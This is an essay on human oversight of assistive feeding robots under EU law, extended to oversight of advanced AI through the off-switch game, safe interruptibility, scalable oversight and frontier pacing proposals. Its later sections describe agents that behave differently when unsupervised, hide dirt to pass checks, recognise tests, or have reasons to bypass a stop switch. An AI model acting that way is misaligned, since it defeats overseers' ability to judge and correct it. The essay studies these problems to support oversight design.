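The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to monitor the system, override it, and stop it in a safe state with a stop button "or a similar procedure", which could include a cheek switch. Article 14 does not specify whether the overseer is the user or a caregiver, and it sets no requirement for physical ability or response time. On a sensible reading, a user who cannot signal for 30 seconds while chewing does not oversee a moving fork effectively, but nobody has tested that reading because the duty does not apply yet.

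Whether Article 14 covers a particular robot depends on how the manufacturer sells it. According to the law firm Freshfields, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the AI is the product itself or a safety component, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Most medical devices in the lowest risk class don't need one, so Article 14 might not cover a simple assistive arm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, it also freed AI-enabled machinery from having to meet the Act's technical obligations directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

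| Rule | Applies from | The overseer it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, for medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | Someone who can monitor and stop the robot, by any means |
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 | Someone who can quickly reach an emergency stop |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest | Must reflect Article 14 |

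An earlier date, 2 December 2027, concerns a separate list of high-risk uses that does not include feeding or washing people.

The Machinery Regulation also requires that people can at all times correct machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, and that such machines stay within a defined task and movement space. The second requirement is more useful to someone with quadriplegia because it works without an overseer. Lawyers could argue over whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving.

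The amended AI Act treats any system whose failure would endanger health as a safety component. It excludes AI used solely for convenience or automation unrelated to safety, but a feeding policy that steers a fork towards a face should count as a safety component, even if its manufacturer describes it as a convenience.

The Act still leaves two gaps. A robot model already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a robot bought in 2029 may never have had to meet Article 14. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system privately, so if a family buys the robot for itself, nobody has a deployer's duty to appoint an overseer. Anyone assessing such a robot should ask for the name of the person who will stop it and their measured response time, whether or not the law requires either.

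### Releasing the robot in stages

A robot can be approved for one kind of task at a time. The stages below are a proposal. Their trial counts come from the 3/*n* rule, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1% after 300 trials without a failure and at 0.1% after 3,000.

| Stage | Supervisor after release | Stop | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact, such as fetching a cup to a table | Caregiver or remote operator on call | The arm halts itself at the edge of a zone around the user | 300 attempts to drive the arm at a mannequin, all blocked |
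| Contact away from the face, such as scratching an arm | Caregiver or remote operator who watches throughout; within call if the user steers a soft tool; in the room for numb skin | A signal the user can give during contact; the arm also retreats at a force or time limit | 3,000 contacts with a force-measuring mannequin, all within this user's limits |
| At the mouth, with the fork stopping in front of it | Caregiver in the room; within call if the user swallows safely and has a tested silent alarm | A signal that works while chewing; separate force and speed limits | 3,000 approaches without a misdirection, 300 tests of the limits, and meals by this user reported with and without help |
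| In the mouth | Caregiver in the room, watching, with the stop in hand | The utensil yields to head movement and withdraws by itself | Trials with people who have real spasms and weak coughs |

The robot may run without anyone able to take over in time at the first stage and, for some users, at the third. The third stage can need less supervision than parts of the second because a user can feel a fork at their lips but may not feel the robot's elbow on their forearm. No published trial yet justifies leaving out the caregiver at the fourth stage.

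Every stage should begin with a supervisor in the room, even if the table allows fewer people later. Permission applies only to one user, one task and one version of the policy. A new version must go through the mannequin tests again, and after a serious near miss the robot returns to full supervision until someone has found and fixed the cause. A user can also stay at an early stage permanently, for example if they only want the robot to fetch things and don't need it to work near their mouth.

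The amended AI Act lets providers of medical devices test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before sale under a testing plan. It also lets member states allow similar tests for machinery.

### The cost of refusing and the right to take risks

Refusing to release a robot leaves the user with whatever care they had before, which has its own risks. Nanavati and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.8 million Americans needed help with eating in 2010 because of a disability. Carers can be hard to find, as Brenda Marquis discovered, and even a willing carer may not solve the problem. For a long time, Tyler Schrenk was so uncomfortable being fed by anyone but his mother that he would not eat if someone else had to feed him. A deployer should therefore compare the robot with the user's actual alternative, which may be a hurried or missed meal.

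The user is also entitled to a say in how much risk is acceptable. Disability advocates speak of the "dignity of risk", the idea that protecting people from every danger denies them an ordinary life. Other adults ride motorcycles and eat oysters without asking permission. A competent user who accepts an occasional pricked lip to eat alone is making the same kind of choice, and should not lose the right to make it because they are paralyzed.

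The user needs good information to make that choice well. After 137 bites without an injury, telling them only "no injuries so far" would be misleading. A more honest account would add that the trial could not rule out two injuries a day, and would explain what the robot's limits prevent and which injuries they might miss. The user also has to be able to change their mind during a meal, so it makes no sense for them to agree to go without a working stop. Their consent does not excuse a manufacturer from fitting a cheap safeguard, such as a force limit. They can reasonably accept having a caregiver in the next room instead of at the table, or letting the robot approach faster within the tested limits.

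A user whose only alternative is going hungry is arguably not choosing the robot freely. This is a good reason to keep human help available during the trial and afterwards, but withholding the robot would leave the user with even fewer options. The danger that consent isn't free is greatest when someone else gains from it. If an insurer cuts paid care hours as soon as the robot passes a stage, the user can no longer go back to being fed by a person, and others will have accepted the risk on the user's behalf.

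## AI systems whose overseers cannot step in

A household can name the person who will stop a feeding robot and time how long they take. Neither is easy for an AI system that writes software or plans experiments, because it may work faster than anyone can read and produce results that few people can evaluate. AI safety researchers began studying this problem years before such systems existed, mostly through theory and small simulated worlds. Their work helps separate an overseer's task of judging what the system is doing from the task of acting on that judgement. A user with quadriplegia can usually judge what a robot is doing but may be unable to stop it in time, whereas the overseers of an advanced AI system may be able to stop it but not know when they should.

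### Costly checks and absent supervisors

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want when they can check only a small part of its work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office they would still be happy with after inspecting it for hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. The robot has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it can pass by hiding dirt instead of removing it. Researchers now also use the term for work that people could not judge well however long they looked.

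Feeding robots have a mild form of this problem. Recording whether the user got the bite is easy, but somebody has to look at the user's skin to find out whether the robot's elbow pressed on a numb forearm, and nobody does that after every bite.

The absent supervisor problem, one of the tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), is whether an agent behaves the same way with and without supervision. The tests take place in small simulated worlds, where the agent learns from a visible reward while researchers score it on a hidden measure that also counts safety. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these tests with agents built on language models.

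*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes an environment where a supervisor is present in half of the runs. In those runs, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a certain tile. When the supervisor is absent, the visible reward omits this penalty, but a hidden measure still includes it. Crossing the tile then earns 47 points on the visible reward but only 17 on the hidden measure, while a safe nine-step detour earns 41 on both. An agent that can tell whether the supervisor is present can therefore gain six visible points by taking the unsafe route when the supervisor is absent.

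*Parenting* (2019) tested a way to remove an agent's incentive to behave differently when unsupervised. A human gave feedback only on actions they could see, so the agent never learned that any action carried a smaller penalty in their absence. After 50 questions to the human, the researchers removed the supervisor from the simulated world. The agent kept to its safe route in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four it ran into a wall, because the world without a supervisor looked different from the one it had trained in.

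Those four failures are the ones that matter for an assistive robot. The user is always present, but the teleoperator who could take over during training is not. That change can disrupt a policy even if it has no incentive to misbehave. For example, a camera that always showed a researcher beside the table during training may show an empty chair after deployment. A deployer can easily check for this by running the mannequin tests both with and without a supervisor in view.

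### Interruptible and corrigible systems

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to build a learning system that people can interrupt without teaching it to seek or avoid interruptions. They called this property safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of an interruption. If π is the system's usual policy and π_INT is what it does when interrupted, such as holding still, then at time step *t* the system follows

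π_INT with probability *I* · θ_*t*, and π otherwise.

Here *I* is 1 if someone is pressing the button and 0 if not, and θ_*t* is the probability that a press takes effect.

Suppose a caregiver often pauses a feeding arm near the user's mouth to wipe their chin. If the arm learns the value of each approach from what actually followed, it might learn to stay at the plate, because approaches seldom end in a bite. An off-policy method values an action by the best continuation available, whether or not it happened, so the pauses need not count against the approach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) report in *The Off-Switch Game* that Orseau and Armstrong proved that off-policy methods can learn the best policy as if nobody had interfered, provided there are some limits on how often interruptions occur.

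If θ_*t*, the probability that pressing the stop button interrupts the robot, is 0.9, one press in ten does nothing. This helps the system keep learning about uninterrupted runs, but nobody should accept it in a stop button for a robot near someone's face. The developer therefore has to hold θ_*t* at 1 around people and collect the uninterrupted runs elsewhere.

Safe interruptibility also aims to keep a stop from affecting what the system learns, whereas the training methods for late and missing corrections use it as feedback. Either can be right, depending on the reason for the stop. If the user paused the robot because the fork hurt, the pause is strong evidence about the robot's approach, whereas a pause to wipe the user's chin is unrelated to it. A developer can tell these pauses apart only if somebody records the reason.

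*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition for AI agents, under which operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with these controls. Developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning and offer graded responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off completely. Most of this would suit a feeding arm, which also needs a mild pause, a full stop and a circuit that works when the policy does not. Reversal is the exception, because nobody can undo an eye injury the way an operator might restore a deleted file from a backup.

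A corrigible system allows people to modify it as well as turn it off to prevent harm, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which takes the idea from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to change a system's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that this produces at best a system with no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

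None of these properties guarantees that a person can use the switch. A feeding arm that halts at every signal is fully interruptible, but it can still injure someone whose signal arrives five seconds late.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's goal is to do as well as possible for the human.

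The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive, which yields *U*, and presses the switch when *U* is negative, which yields 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, deferring is always at least as good as the other two options. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

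Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being worth +1, such as a successful bite of food, and a 5% chance of being worth −50, such as an injury. These odds are only illustrative, since a robot that injured people in 5% of bites would never be used outside the laboratory. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.95, because the human blocks every harmful action and allows every good one.

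The gain from deferring comes entirely from the human's knowledge. If the robot were switched off at random, deferring would be worth some fraction of E[*U*] and could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that knew *U* exactly would also gain nothing by deferring, and would lose by it if the human sometimes chose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent a system's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done.

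### A human who cannot press in time

This game assumes that the human never fumbles the switch. The extension below drops that assumption. It is an illustration for a user with quadriplegia, not a published result, although it is a special case of the general formula in the original paper, which allows for any pattern of human responses.

Suppose the human still judges perfectly, but with probability *q* fails to press the switch when the action is harmful, and the action then goes ahead. Let *U*⁺ be the size of the gain (zero if the action is harmful) and *U*⁻ the size of the loss (zero if it is not). Deferring is then worth

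E[*U*⁺] − *q*E[*U*⁻].

In the example, E[*U*⁺] is 0.95 and E[*U*⁻] is 2.5. With *q* = 0.4, deferring is worth 0.95 − 1.0 = −0.05, slightly worse than not moving. The break-even point is *q* = 0.95 / 2.5 = 0.38, so the robot should stop itself if the user misses more than 38% of harmful movements.

However, the possibility of a missed press never gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch, because deferring beats acting at once by (1 − *q*)E[*U*⁻], which is positive as long as the user catches some harmful actions.

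The formula also shows how the robot should interpret silence. Suppose the robot acts only if the user approves, and the user fails to signal approval with the same probability *q*. Each failure now means a missed bite but no injury, so deferring is worth (1 − *q*)E[*U*⁺]. The table compares the two rules.

| Chance that the signal fails (*q*) | Silence lets the action proceed | Silence stops the action |
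|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −1.55 | 0 |

The difference between the columns is −*q* E[*U*]. The robot should therefore treat silence as an instruction to stop whenever its action would do more harm than good on average if nobody could intervene. This is the argument for hold-to-run controls. Where the average is positive, as when a robot brings a cup to a table, making the user approve every movement would lose more benefit than the harm it prevented.

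A designer can also reduce the harm without changing *q*. If a force limit cut the injury from 50 to 5, E[*U*⁻] would fall to 0.25, and the action would be worth 0.70 even if nobody could press a switch. Without the force limit, a switch that failed one time in ten would give the same 0.70. For a user who cannot signal during part of every bite, the force limit is the safer choice.

Accidental presses can make deferring worse than acting at once. If a spasm blocks a good action with probability *f*, deferring is worth (1 − *f*)E[*U*⁺] − *q*E[*U*⁻]. Suppose the worst outcome is a dropped piece of food, worth −1, with *f* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4. Deferring is then worth 0.835, but acting at once is worth 0.90. In this model, a robot that considered only dropped food would do better to ignore the switch. Designers should still not build a robot that ignores it, because the same switch has to work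 when the fork is heading for an eye. It would be better to use a switch that spasms do not trigger.

### How published versions treat human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. (β measured how reliable the person was in the earlier formula for reading stop signals, so the two scales run in opposite directions.) This human errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 1, they practically never let an action worth −50 through, but they block 27% of actions worth +1. To make them miss 40% of the −50 actions, β has to rise to about 123, and by then they also block half of the good ones. No value of β describes a person with sound judgement and an unreliable switch.

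Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the difference between being unable to judge a robot's behaviour and being unable to physically intervene. Their example of a poor overseer is a toddler riding alone in a driverless car, who should not have a big red off switch because they cannot tell whether the car is driving badly. They add that this argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

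For the noisy human, they also worked out how much a robot gains by deferring. If its beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain over its next best option is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(*C*).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and P(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is unsure (large σ²) and faces a discerning human (large π′) should defer. If Δ is negative, the robot does better by following its own guess, acting when μ is positive and switching itself off when μ is negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance for irrational humans and notes that a robot too unsure of what the human wants asks so often that it is of little use.

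Garber and colleagues introduced a partially observable version of the game, in which the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation. In one example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

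| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. The human's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This gives an overall average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs older code, whose worst outcome is mild, without asking and asks only about newer code. So even a system that has the same goals as a perfectly rational human can do better by sometimes not asking.

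Garber and colleagues prove that the system can always defer if the human knows everything the system knows, and never needs to defer if the system knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the system defer less often under the best joint strategy.

A feeding robot and its user are between the extremes. The user knows when a cough is coming, and a touch sensor may detect pressure that the user cannot feel on their forearm. It makes sense for the robot to pull away from the forearm without asking, but to let the user decide when to take a bite. The theory doesn't support letting the robot continue just because its sensors are better, since the user still knows things that the sensors can't detect.

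The model also assumes that asking is no burden. According to Garber and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. Someone who answers by turning their head makes a small effort for every question, and may have stopped answering carefully by the end of a meal.

### Unable to act, or unable to judge

The table compares the user of a feeding robot with the overseers of an advanced AI system, such as one that designs and runs its own experiments.

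| | User with a C3 injury | Overseers of an advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the action | Usually can, except for contact on numb skin | Often cannot, if the work is beyond their expertise |
| Stopping the system | Only if they have a signal free and the arm is slow enough | Usually can, once they decide to |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Seconds to months |
| Likely error | Missing a harmful action | Missing harmful actions and blocking good ones |
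| Possible substitute | Caregiver, remote operator or monitor | Another AI system |
| Who can check the substitute | The user, after the meal | People who may be unable to judge the original work |

It is useful to distinguish overseers who cannot act in time from those who cannot judge the action, because they need different remedies. The two problems can overlap, since a user cannot judge contact they do not feel, and people who run fast software agents may know exactly what is wrong and still press the button too late. A better switch, a slower arm or a softer fork helps someone who cannot act in time, but not an overseer who would approve the harmful action anyway. That overseer needs help with judging, which is the job the robot's user does best of the six that robot-learning methods give a supervisor.

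A substitute also splits the role of the human in the off-switch game, who is both the principal, on whose behalf the system acts, and the person with the switch. When a caregiver holds the switch, the user is still the principal, but the caregiver may press it because they are hurried or nervous. In the example, a caregiver who stopped every harmful movement but also half of the good ones would reduce the value of deferring from 0.95 to 0.475. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human as one way to complicate their model, but leave it for later work.

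### AI systems as substitute overseers

Unlike a caregiver who stands in for the user mainly to provide physical help, an AI system standing in for a human overseer has to exercise judgement, and the evidence that it can is mixed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. A model wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers independently scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and that the researchers judged with strong confidence.

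The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared answers to different research questions, which implies that it matched them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Most other models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

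To see what these numbers mean in the off-switch example, suppose an overseer classifies both good and harmful actions correctly with probability *p*. Deferring to them is worth 0.95*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds about 72%. Deferring is worth +0.16 at 77% and −0.43 at 60%, so at 60% the system would do better to stop. Comparing two research proposals is a different task from spotting a harmful action, so these values don't estimate how safe any real overseer would be. But they show that deferring to an overseer who is somewhat better than chance can be worse than having no overseer and keeping the system switched off.

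*TASTE* is limited evidence. It used 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. One reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, because the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. AI systems do better on questions that can be settled by measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, that can be scored with public benchmarks. The best methods reduced these failures significantly.

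The same division appears in robots, where a force threshold is easier to trust than a learned prediction that a bite will go wrong. An AI overseer is most convincing when people could have checked the answer but lacked the time, which is the original sense of scalable oversight. If people could not have checked it, a benchmark like *TASTE* can only score against human opinions, and the people in *TASTE* agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

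Caregivers are easier to evaluate than AI overseers. Their attention fades when the robot works well, but a deployer can measure this by timing their responses in an unannounced test. After a caregiver stops the robot, the user can say whether the stop was necessary. An AI overseer does not get tired, but if it resembles the system it watches, the two may make the same mistakes, as a failure monitor does when it uses the policy's own features.

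### Speed limits for arms and for AI

When a user responds slowly, a designer can slow the robot. In November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits for AI development that follow a similar logic.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI that is smarter than humans, may become relative to people. The post gives a reason that applies even to a system with no bad intentions: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In this case, the overseer is able to switch the system off but does not understand it well enough to judge when to do so.

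*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke it.

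The proposal therefore resembles the staged release of a feeding robot more than a speed limit. It restricts how far ahead the system may get, much as the 5 cm allowance in the time budget restricts how far the fork may travel after a mistake, but it sets no number. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies agree on a threshold for monitoring, since failing it would at least mean something definite. Until they do, the comparison with the fork supports Downes's view, because an assessor would not accept an allowance that the manufacturer can revise at will and nobody else checks.

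Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is now the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for laws that restrict the speed of AI development more directly, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

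A waiting period helps only if overseers can find a serious flaw before it ends. If the wait were 14 days and finding a flaw took 60, a flawed model could work on its successor for 46 days before anyone found the flaw. For a robot, the assessor first measures the user's response time and then derives the robot's speed from it. A developer that chose 14 days without first measuring how long overseers take to find flaws would be reversing that order.

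Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and the waiting period to slowing down to 85. On this view, the only safe course is to stop the car. Robot practice supports this reasoning, because a safe speed depends on knowing the distance to the hazard. An arm that has lost track of the user's face should not approach it at any speed.

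Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. When a feeding arm halts, the user waits for a bite, but no rival arm takes over. The disagreement therefore depends on whether other AI developers would stop too, which studying assistive robots cannot settle.

### Where the comparison breaks down

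A feeding robot can injure the person it feeds, but the harm stays in one room and the developer can recall the robot. Some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could do irreversible harm to very large numbers of people. In the off-switch example, raising the loss from 50 to 5,000 lowers the break-even point from *q* = 0.38 to 0.0038, so the overseer could miss only about one harmful action in 260. A developer could demonstrate that miss rate for a feeding robot by staging nearly 800 emergencies with a mannequin, with none missed. Nobody can stage a real catastrophe 800 times, so the statistical methods that justify releasing a robot offer much less help with such an AI system.

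A feeding arm also does not behave strategically. It has no model of its supervisor and no plan that a stop would disrupt, and the designer does the calculations that the robot performs in the off-switch game. The failure rate *q* measured in a test should therefore hold at mealtimes if the conditions match. If a system could recognise a test, matching the conditions would be harder, and a good result would be weaker evidence of how the system behaved afterwards. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since even a simple learner can learn to avoid stops by never approaching the place where they occur, as the simulated lunar lander did. But an engineer can find that fault by watching the arm hover over the plate.

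These differences limit what each field can borrow from the other. Some rules, such as trusting a stop that has passed 300 tests, work for a robot arm because it cannot scheme, and they need further support before anyone applies them to advanced AI. Someone deploying a feeding robot needs a switch the user can reach and a force limit in case the switch fails, but does not need to solve corrigibility.

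Another risk is describing humanity as paralysed in front of a superior machine, which uses disabled people as a metaphor for helplessness. Users with quadriplegia in the first ADA study resolved two-thirds of the problems at their meals, and Jonathan Ko reprogrammed the arm's resting position so that one button would bring the fork to his mouth. The metaphor also implies that their lack of control is inevitable, although much of it comes from equipment that other people designed and could design differently.

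Comparing overseers of advanced AI to a user with quadriplegia is also inaccurate about AI. Such a user generally knows what the robot should do and needs a faster way to make it happen. If overseers were in that position, better switches would solve most of their problem. The toddler in the driverless car is a better image for people who have the switch but cannot tell when to press it.
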